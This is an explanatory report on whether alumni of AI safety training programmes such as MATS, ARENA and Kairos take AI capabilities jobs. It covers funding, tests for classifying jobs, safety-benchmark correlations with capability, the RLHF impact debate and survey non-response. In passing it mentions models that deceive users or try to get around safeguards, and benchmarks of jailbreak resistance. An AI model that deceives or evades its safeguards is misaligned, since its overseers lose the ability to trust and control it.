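# Valuing capabilities work done by alumni of AI safety training programmes

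## Training programmes, their funders and the worry about capabilities jobs

An AI safety training programme is a fellowship, bootcamp or course that prepares people to work on reducing the risk of severe harm from AI systems. Charitable funders pay for several of the largest programmes because they think advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong and too few people are working to prevent it. Some of the jobs open to alumni are at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. Some of those jobs consist of making the models more capable. Funders and programme staff disagree about whether to count such a job as a harm done by the programme, a benefit or neither, and they have little data to settle the question.

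### What a fellow does

Boyd Kane spent January to March 2026 at MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with established ones for about 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. He writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) that he arrived with no doctorate, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference. He had never used a GPU, the kind of chip researchers use to train AI models.

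MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. Applicants now start by submitting short essays and the names of two referees and taking a reasoning test. Those on the empirical track then take tests of coding and research judgement. Finally, mentors read the applications to their own "streams", interview some applicants and rank them. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by someone who won a place for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience to put on a résumé. This applicant wrote about 4,500 words of answers for nine streams. Eight rejected the applicant, and the ninth, which OpenAI's safety team runs, accepted them after a 25-minute interview.

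Kane's mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who mentor alongside full-time jobs. Mentor and fellow meet for half an hour a week by default, according to *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, while a separate research manager coaches the fellow on everything else. But Turner and Cloud each meet every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, according to *Team Shard*, their description of the stream. Fellows in Kane's stream spent about five of the 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments before settling on projects. They then built datasets, trained language models on them, ran many variants at once and defended the results every Thursday.

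All of this costs money that most newcomers do not have. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week in Kane's cohort. He and his teammate asked for $3,000 more, and a few fellows used more than $40,000 of computing in three months. Kane had assumed he could pay for such experiments from his salary if MATS rejected him, but he now thinks that would be largely impossible. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, in technical streams, up to $16,000 a month of computing. Over three months, that comes to as much as $67,000 per fellow before housing, meals, travel and staff. In a 2024 funding appeal, MATS estimated the full cost per fellow, excluding staff time, at about $35,000.

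Kane advises fellows to leave the job search until after the main programme, because a good reference from a mentor is worth more than the hours spent on applications. He estimates that roughly 10–15% of his cohort had job offers during the programme or shortly after. Many of the others go on to an extension of six to 12 months, which pays a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS grants extensions to more than 80% of those who apply. Kane took the extension. He submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, moved to London to continue the research, and planned to look for the job that would most reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

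He also suspects that the extension exists because fellows would otherwise finish, need money for rent and take the first well-paid capabilities job they came across. He says he is reading between the lines, and MATS gave another reason in its 2024 appeal, that two months are sometimes too short to tell who is a promising researcher. Still, he is a fellow inside the programme, and he sees a capabilities job as what happens to people who run out of time. The outcome MATS advertises is more like that of Joseph Bloom, who graduated from an earlier cohort, now heads model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute and appears in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

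### The programmes and their funders

MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London that many people take before a fellowship such as MATS. Its May and June 2026 round had 26 in-person participants. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety, governance and biosecurity, says it has trained over 7,000 people, and gives grants for career changes. SPAR matches mentees with mentors for research projects on a much larger scale than MATS. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

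Field-building means running or funding activities that bring people into AI safety, such as training programmes. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which calls this work "capacity-building" and gets its money mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy described the aim as helping new talent into work on the risks of transformative AI, and listed MATS and BlueDot among its past grantees.

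*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. (The funder's total across all causes was over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).) The other funders that matter for training programmes are far smaller:

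- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans $20–40 million for 2026.
- Manifund moved about $6 million in 2025. It is an open platform on which "regrantors", individuals with a budget to give away, make their own decisions in public.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. The bulletin estimates its giving at about $3 million, less than in the past, and describes it as being in transition.

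Most of this money goes to things other than training, and no public total separates the two. Individual grants vary widely. ARENA received about $1 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), while Kairos announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Few people make these decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient Giving's AI staff, says a new AI grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year. A grantmaker with that workload has little time to trace where a programme's alumni ended up.

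### One set of skills, two kinds of work

Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, while safety work is work that mainly aims to reduce the risk of severe harm from them. For example, finding a cheaper way to train a model to write software is capabilities work, and testing whether a model deceives its users is safety work.

The two researchers do much the same work day to day. Each builds a dataset, trains a model on it, runs dozens of variants overnight, and works out whether the difference in the results is real. They differ in the quantity they measure at the end. The skills Kane picked up, such as running 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two for a whole night, would be as useful on a team improving a commercial model.

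Programmes select applicants for the same skills that capabilities jobs require. To rank applicants for its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS gave half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Half of the technical score was machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. A company hiring for capabilities work could use that technical score almost unchanged. MATS assesses motivation through essays on how applicants think about AI safety, but essays predict what someone will want to do in three years less reliably than a coding test measures whether they can code.

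The two definitions also overlap, because one classifies work by its effect and the other by its aim. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said around the start of 2026 that "all safety work is capabilities work", in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. This was a friendly setting, since MATS sponsors the podcast and its host is a donor. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the answers they prefer. Researchers worried about safety developed it to steer models. It also made models pleasant and useful enough to sell, and Kidd thinks it helped to start the boom that followed ChatGPT. People in the field call such a side effect a capabilities externality.

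### The worry

The simplest form of the worry is that a grant meant to lower the risk from AI may supply staff to the companies whose progress creates that risk. This happens if the funder pays for an engineer's stipend, computing and introductions during training, and the engineer then joins a frontier company.

When Kairos announced its $50 million, one commenter asked how it would make sure that the people it trains do not help AI companies move faster, and added that even good safety work might have that effect. Someone who runs a university AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome and teaches them to judge whether a job at a company does any good. The group's organiser also argued that it is acceptable for some trainees to go into capabilities work. So few people work on safety, the organiser said, that training one capabilities researcher for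 every safety researcher would probably still be worth it, and the true ratio is likely much better.

MATS has long taken a relaxed view of where alumni go. Its 2024 appeal counted those who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more alignment-relevant work than before or gain skills for a later safety job. That standard seems reasonable, but it is easy to meet, because almost any technical job builds skills that a safety team might later want.

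### What a funder would need to know

A funder needs to know how many alumni take capabilities jobs to judge whether the worry is serious for a given programme. Programmes instead publish how many take safety jobs, which doesn't show what the other alumni are doing. Kairos found around 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field.

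The funder also needs to know what would have happened if the programme had not run or the person had not been hired. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream gave up a place on a machine-learning master's at Carnegie Mellon, which they call their best alternative. Without MATS, this person would probably still have entered AI, somewhat later, with similar technical skills and perhaps fewer friends in AI safety. MATS would therefore have done little to cause any capabilities job that followed. The same reasoning reduces the credit a programme deserves for a safety job, though programmes mention this less often. Kairos does say it is unsure how many of its 80 cases it caused, but argues that a large fraction are mostly its doing, based on surveys before and after its programmes and on people who had dealt with no other organisation.

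People who agree that the danger from AI is severe disagree about how each capabilities hire affects the speed and conduct of its development. Kidd calls the current race reckless and thinks that AI matching human abilities would be more dangerous the sooner it came. But he believes that market forces will get it built regardless, that a shutdown is unrealistic, and that much of the best safety research became possible only once models were good enough to study. On that view, one more engineer at a company changes the date very little, and a conscientious one may improve how the company behaves. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. Someone who thinks such measures could work has more reason to object to each engineer who speeds up development. Some funders of AI safety are not trying to slow AI down. The same bulletin describes Schmidt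 Sciences' broader AI portfolio as partly about accelerating capabilities, and puts expected 2026 funding from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million.

The last quantity is the value of the alumni who do go into safety, and two sensible people disagreed widely about it in the comments on Kairos's announcement. The first commenter, unpersuaded, offered a thought experiment in which AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the companies employ 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a programme adds ten of each. Safety staff grow by 10% and capabilities staff by about 1%, which looks good for safety. But suppose instead that the companies cannot go faster without safety staff to make their products fit to release,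 while high salaries attract as many capabilities researchers as they want. Then ten more safety researchers make room for 90 more capabilities researchers, and the whole enterprise grows by 10%. In that case the harm comes from the alumni who went into safety, and the ten who took capabilities jobs hardly matter, since the companies would have filled those posts anyway.

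## Which jobs count as capabilities work

That example assumed that someone had already sorted the alumni. With a real cohort, someone has to decide from a list of job titles which ones are capabilities jobs, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that it found no authoritative definition even of AI safety research and had to write its own. Every later figure in the valuation depends on how these jobs are classified, and two people can look at the same alumni and report capabilities shares that differ by a factor of two without either making a mistake.

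### Four tests and five jobs

A funder could sort jobs in four ways:

- By employer: anyone at a frontier AI company does capabilities work.
- By team: members of a company's safety team do safety work, and its other technical staff do capabilities work.
- By task: the label depends on the quantity the person tries to improve from day to day.
- By effect: the label depends on whether the main result of the work is that AI systems become more capable.

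Funders care about a job's effect, but a CV doesn't show it, so the other tests serve as proxies. Looking up someone's employer takes a minute, but learning what they do all day takes a frank conversation.

The table applies the tests to five jobs that alumni might take. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing internally. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. A training environment is a simulated, automatically scored task that a model practises on.

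| Job | Employer | Team | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher on a frontier company's safety team | Capabilities | Safety | Safety | Unclear |
| Engineer at a frontier company who trains models from human feedback | Capabilities | Depends on the company | Mostly capabilities | Disputed |
| Pretraining engineer who worries about catastrophe | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
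| Designer, at a nonprofit, of evaluations that developers then train towards | Safety | Safety | Depends on what the evaluation measures | Possibly capabilities |
| Founder of a company that sells training environments to AI developers | Not capabilities | No team to classify | Capabilities | Probably capabilities |

The tests agree only on the pretraining engineer, and none of them takes the engineer's worry into account, though some people think it should count. A reader commenting on Richard Ngo's essay *Defining alignment research* proposed defining alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, by the researcher's own goals. The reader argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term impact because people usually state them. Ngo objected that this definition would include someone who designs a frontier training run in order to study the resulting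 model for safety, and said he would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. A programme that surveys its own alumni faces a further problem, because they have an obvious reason to describe their motives favourably to the people who paid for their training.

The effects of interpretability research are disputed, which makes these jobs harder to classify than they look. Ngo thinks that Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability, has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Another commenter in the same discussion considers Olah's work roughly irrelevant to alignment. They disagree only about the size of the safety benefit, and how the same insights affect a company's products is a further question.

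An evaluation designer who never works at a frontier company may still give every such company a target to aim at. A test of whether a model can carry out long software projects is useful to people who want a warning of dangerous abilities, and equally useful to a developer who wants to know whether the latest training run worked. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about priorities in AI reliability and security research, similarly worried that the dual-use advances enabled by research on forecasting new capabilities could offset its safety benefits.

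The founder's work does not count as capabilities work under the employer test, because the company sells to AI developers but is not one itself. A founder might reply that the environments teach something narrow, such as filling in tax forms. Ngo classes work that improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far as "applications research", which counts as neither alignment nor capabilities. That defence seems fair for a product with one narrow use, but it is much weaker if customers buy environments in bulk to improve their general models. In that case, one founder may contribute more to capabilities than several employees of any single developer.

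Ngo offers a reasonable rule for applying the task test. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same distinction, and argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. By this rule, an engineer hunting for rare deception does safety work and an engineer raising the average user rating does capabilities work, even if they work together. Ngo meant the rule as a guide to which research to support. He doubts that anyone can sort research by its impact case by case, because good research tends to be useful in several fields and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good.

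### Capabilities externalities

The task and effect tests give different answers when safety work has capabilities externalities, meaning that it also makes models generally smarter. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes checking for these by asking whether a model that improves on a safety metric has also improved in general ability. The paper describes the effect of such gains on overall safety as mixed, since a smarter model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

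Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by matching its stated confidence to how often it is right, or by being more honest about what it believes. Knowing more facts is ordinary capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They make a similar point about training models on user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a project framed as teaching "human values" can amount to making the model smarter.

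"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" recommends that researchers measure safety and general capability before and after applying a method, and show that safety improved relative to capability. It advises more cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. It shows that this is possible for anomaly detection, where a model flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection with little gain in accuracy.

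One objection is that some safety problems only show up in more capable models, which is close to Kidd's view. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out how one might test whether safety depends on capability. If it does, safety results should cluster soon after new frontier models appear, and inside the companies that own them. If not, the lags should be long and variable. Hendrycks and Mazeika's answer is also awkward for their own proposal, because if the rest of the field will supply capabilities anyway, a small externality from a safety project does little harm.

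This check is much harder to apply to a job than to a method. A researcher can switch a method on and off, but nobody can rerun a company's year without one of its engineers.

### Do safety benchmarks just track capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, with Hendrycks among them, asked whether the field's own safety metrics were measuring anything separate from capability. Their method has three steps:

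1. They took scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and exam questions. They arranged the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They found the set of weights w along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The capabilities score of model i is then the weighted sum of its results, Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
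3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The safety benchmarks ranged very widely:

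| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
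| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a bigger model and announce the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

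This counts against the team test. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when they would have considered it ordinary capabilities research from anyone else. GPQA shows how the same thing can happen with the evaluation designer's work. Its creators hoped that it would help people learn to supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues classed it as a capabilities benchmark, and two years later *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of two measures of plain knowledge.

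But the correlations are limited evidence about jobs, because they compare finished models and do not measure what anyone's work added. If a safety score rises with capability, it will probably improve as models get bigger even if nobody works on it, so a person who does may be wasting their time without speeding up capabilities. A low correlation doesn't show that the work is harmless either. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had a negative correlation with capability, yet a company may need it before it can sell the model to a bank. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency, for lack of established benchmarks, so their results are of little use in judging interpretability jobs.

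Work on newer models supports the general warning, but casts some doubt on the idea that each benchmark has one fixed correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same property, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones, did measure something distinct. Scoring method was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks agreed. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

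Wang and colleagues studied four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of agents at work. Across 20 models, the correlation between R-Judge and a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when they weighted safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 when they scored just the safe ones. The safe-only correlation had been 0.85 for their first nine models. The samples are small, but a measure that changes this much with 11 more models is a poor basis for labelling anyone's work. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

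*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a threshold. Based on the evidence from R-Judge, a project could pass or fail depending on which models the fund tested.

### The dispute over human feedback

Kidd's example of safety work that became capabilities work was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a model does. Once the method looked ready for products, some of his colleagues began applying it to them and eventually split off into a separate team. Under the team test, an engineer who moved with them could have gone from safety work to capabilities work while running much the same code. The task test suggests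 that RLHF is capabilities work, at least for someone whose goal is higher user ratings, since Ren and colleagues found that such ratings rise with capability.

The argument about effects began in earnest after ChatGPT's release. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published that January. He argued that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious schemes use the same components. He also thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He expected any delay from avoiding RLHF to be partly made up later, when people would discover more abruptly how capable the models were.

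In a footnote added much later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he contributed a few tenths of a percent of the progress over the period, and thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver was baffled by the claim about revenue. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He did not accept that someone else would have done the RLHF work, because the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because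 it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good the models already were. He added in an Alignment Forum reply that the team behind ChatGPT would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Oliver answered that the team's leader, John Schulman, also had safety motives and might have stayed away if someone had argued the point forcefully.

Two pieces of evidence came up in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3 that differed mainly in whether they were trained with RLHF or with a simpler method that used answers people had rated highly. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, though the newer version may also have had better underlying data. Oliver pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he considered too erratic to be a viable product. He believed Microsoft had built it with the next-best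 alternative to RLHF. If true, that would be strong evidence for his side, but it relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

The two disagreed less than it first appeared. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Oliver still thought each dollar of the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money would go directly towards building general AI.

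Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. This is too simple because, as Christiano pointed out, doing something earlier and differently has its own effects, and any harm still has to be weighed against the good that came with it. But the argument is a valid objection to anyone who claims full credit for the safety benefits of RLHF while insisting that its commercial effects were inevitable.

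Jobs are hard to classify partly because "more capable" has two meanings. *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes the range of things a system can do from how well it serves its users. Christiano thinks RLHF mainly made models more useful and did not add directly dangerous abilities. But usefulness still brings in money, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, since nobody can make good use of a system they cannot control. If so, a safety team that solves such a problem removes an obstacle for the whole company, even if benchmark scores don't rise.

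If a funder classifies jobs by their effects, it is hard to decide which effects to leave out. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that even pure safety research could raise the risk of catastrophe, because cautious companies would adopt it and slow down while reckless ones pulled ahead. Others say that safety teams lend their employers legitimacy. These arguments may be right, but they don't give a funder a way to count alumni. Christiano was unusually influential, yet the estimated effect of his work on AI timelines is only days, and that of the entire release of ChatGPT is only weeks. An ordinary engineer's effect would be far smaller, and nobody could agree on whether it was helpful or harmful. The task test is probably the best available way to count alumni, with the contested jobs listed separately.

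### Ten alumni, counted twice

The following ten people are invented, and include the five from the earlier table. The first six work at frontier AI companies.

| Alumnus | By employer | By task |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | Capabilities | Safety |
| Tester who looks for deception before release | Capabilities | Safety |
| Engineer who builds filters against bioweapons requests | Capabilities | Safety |
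| Author of the company's safety policy | Capabilities | Safety |
| Engineer who trains models from human feedback | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Pretraining engineer who worries about catastrophe | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Evaluation designer at a nonprofit | Safety | Safety |
| Founder of a training-environment company | Not capabilities | Capabilities |
| Researcher at a government safety institute | Safety | Safety |
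| Doctoral student who studies rare model failures | Safety | Safety |

Six of the ten do capabilities work if jobs are classified by employer, but only three do if jobs are classified by task. Classifying by task moves four people at frontier companies out of capabilities and moves the founder in.

Two of the labels in the task column are debatable. A funder who considers human-feedback training safety work would count two capabilities workers instead of three. A funder who considers it capabilities work, and also counts the nonprofit's evaluation work because developers are training towards the evaluation, would count four. In the employer column, including companies that supply the frontier developers would add the founder and raise the share from 60% to 70%.

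The organiser who defended Kairos thought that one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be a good trade. Under the employer test, with the founder counted as neither, this cohort has six capabilities workers and three safety workers, which is well above that ratio. When jobs are classified by task, the cohort is well below it, with three capabilities workers and seven safety workers.

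## How many alumni take capabilities jobs

It is hard to count how many alumni take capabilities jobs, because many never tell the programme where they went. MATS, which has published more about this than most programmes, reported in 2024 that 1.4% of the alumni who answered its survey were working on capabilities. People discussing MATS online have since quoted 10%. The difference may be due more to how MATS counted than to alumni changing direction.

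### One person in 72

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. About 35 respondents (49%) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, where "control" means safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. About 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) was working or interning on capabilities. The remaining 15 or so were doing something else, such as a postdoc on unrelated topics.

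In an online discussion, one defender of MATS compared the 1.4% with the 49% and concluded that three alumni go into capabilities for every hundred who take safety jobs. The arithmetic is right, but the 1.4% is one respondent out of 72. Even if those 72 had been a random sample of the first four cohorts, a standard 95% interval would allow for as many as nine capabilities workers among all the alumni, or about 6%.

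MATS originally published the figure as 7%, or five people, and then corrected it to 1.4%. Two of the five had not finished the programme in time to be in the survey's scope. Two others first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Including those two would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS reports this number too but considers it misleading, because several other alumni also answered late and it adds only the ones in capabilities. That seems fair, though excluding just four people accounted for the whole drop from 7% to 1.4%.

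MATS also published how the three eligible alumni who chose "capabilities" described their jobs:

- "Pretraining team at Anthropic"
- "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic"
- "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator run by the company Entrepreneur First

A funder who classifies jobs by task would count the person on the pretraining team, be unsure about the one who combined pretraining with alignment, and probably want to know more about the startups before counting the third. So self-description can overstate capabilities work as well as understate it. Understatement seems more likely overall, because someone who trains models from human feedback can honestly describe the job as alignment work.

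The survey also didn't show how many alumni worked at AI companies in any role. When a reader asked, MATS replied that people on company safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had also chosen "capabilities". It said it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and would share the results.

### The 85 who did not answer

If the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not answer. The true share who took capabilities jobs therefore depends more on those 85 than on the 72 who answered.

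Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents in capabilities, and q the share of non-respondents in capabilities. The true share is rp + (1 − r)q. MATS measured r and p, but not q. If, for illustration, 20% of non-respondents had gone into capabilities, that would be 17 people. Adding the one respondent in capabilities makes 18 out of 157, or about 11%. The table shows the result for other invented values of q.

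| Assumed share of silent alumni in capabilities | Silent alumni in capabilities | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 5% | about 4 | 3% |
| 10% | about 9 | 6% |
| 20% | 17 | 11% |
| 30% | about 26 | 17% |

The published 1.4% is correct for the whole group only if the alumni who ignored the survey went into capabilities about as rarely as the 72 who answered it, which is hard to believe. Someone on a pretraining team has little reason to fill in a form from an AI safety charity, and may expect the charity to be disappointed. But an alumnus who left AI for ordinary software engineering also has little reason to reply, and a contented safety researcher may just be busy. Safety researchers probably make up a smaller share of the non-respondents than of the respondents, but the other non-respondents aren't necessarily all in capabilities.

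Non-response also affects the figure MATS prefers to emphasise, which is that 78% of respondents were working on alignment in some form. If only half of the alumni who didn't respond were doing so, the share among all alumni would be about 63%.

A programme could estimate q by picking 30 of the 85 silent alumni at random and trying hard to find out what each of them does, from public profiles, former mentors or a phone call. If three of the 30 did capabilities work, the best estimate of q would be 10%, and the best estimate for all alumni would be about 6%. Thirty people is a small sample, but it would be much more informative than another 30 volunteers because it would cover people the survey missed.

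### From 1.4% to 10%

The higher figures come from online comments. In a discussion of whether talent programmes are good value for donors, one commenter wrote that 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety and 10% on capabilities, and that 27% worked at AI companies. Someone writing on behalf of MATS cited its longitudinal career data and put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among alumni at 8:1. The first commenter's percentages give the same ratio, so both commenters probably used the same data. Neither commenter said how many alumni the data covered, when MATS collected it, or how MATS defined a capabilities job.

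The word "longitudinal" suggests that these figures come from the individual tracking that MATS promised in 2024. If so, better coverage could explain the whole increase. The true share in 2024 would already have been 10% if about 15 of the 85 silent alumni (17%) were working in capabilities. That proportion is high but not absurd.

Time could explain much of it too. The 21 or so respondents who were doing independent research in 2024 mostly had no employer, and independent researchers tend to depend on grants that run out. One alumnus said in the survey that they had applied for safety positions for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful. In another invented example, if five of the 21 later took capabilities jobs, the share of the same 72 people in such jobs would rise from 1.4% to about 8%, even though everyone had answered truthfully.

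The population has also changed. MATS had 446 alumni by around the start of 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, so most attended after the first four programmes. The later cohorts graduated into a much larger AI industry, with more jobs of every kind. A researcher who sorts alumni by job title may also use different categories from an alumnus who picks an option on a form. Without the underlying counts, nobody outside MATS can tell how much each factor contributed.

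Citing the two numbers as a sevenfold increase in alumni going into capabilities would therefore be a mistake. The 10% is probably the better figure for MATS today, because it seems to come from looking alumni up instead of waiting for them to reply. But it deserves less confidence than a published table would, and a funder considering a large grant should ask MATS for the counts.

The commenter also doesn't make clear whether the 27% is a share of all alumni or only of those working on safety. If it is a share of all alumni, at least 17% of them work at AI companies on something other than capabilities, since only 10% work on capabilities. A funder who counts everyone at an AI company as a capabilities worker would then put the share at 27%, while one who counts by task would put it at 10%. The value of an 8:1 ratio depends on how much harm one capabilities worker does compared with the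 good one safety worker does.

If MATS had about 446 alumni before 2026 and 75% of them work in the field, as it later claimed, roughly 110 are unaccounted for.

### Surveys taken too soon

MATS's follow-up of its extension programme shows how little a programme can learn about its alumni's jobs in the first few months. The extension ran from April to July 2024 with 36 fellows, and 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview about five months after it ended. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had not found a job.

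Those three groups add up to 100%, so a reader who saw only the headline figures would assume that no one had gone into capabilities. But further down, MATS mentions that one person had joined a frontier company in a technical role outside safety. That is one in 18, or about 6%, though the sample is too small to base an estimate on.

The larger problem is that half the respondents had not settled anywhere. A third were doing independent research, and three were unemployed. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. Some presumably kept applying, and a survey in December 2024 could not show whether they later joined a safety team, took a capabilities job because it was the offer they had, or gave up on AI companies. MATS acknowledges that careers often take longer than this to take shape, and that the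 respondents may not be representative.

A newer survey, used in a May 2026 analysis of how MATS selects fellows (MATS, 2026), has similar problems. It went out in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, a little over a quarter of the 446 alumni MATS had a few months later. MATS warns that the sample is self-selected and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni", and advises treating the results as closer to an upper bound on the programme's impact.

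The analysis covers 106 of those responses. It excludes cohorts before the fourth, whose members had had the most time to change jobs. Almost a third of the 106 responses came from the eighth cohort or its extension, the last before January 2026, so many of those respondents had barely started whatever they did next.

The survey recorded types of employer but had no category for capabilities work. Its published results are also hard to interpret. Adding up the cohorts gives about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. The two could overlap if a safety team at a frontier company counts as both, but 81% is still three times the commenter's figure for AI companies. The text below the results gives 50–80% or more for AI safety organisations, which doesn't match the 95% either. The analysis also counts blank answers as "no". Without clear definitions, a funder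 should not use the frontier-lab figure.

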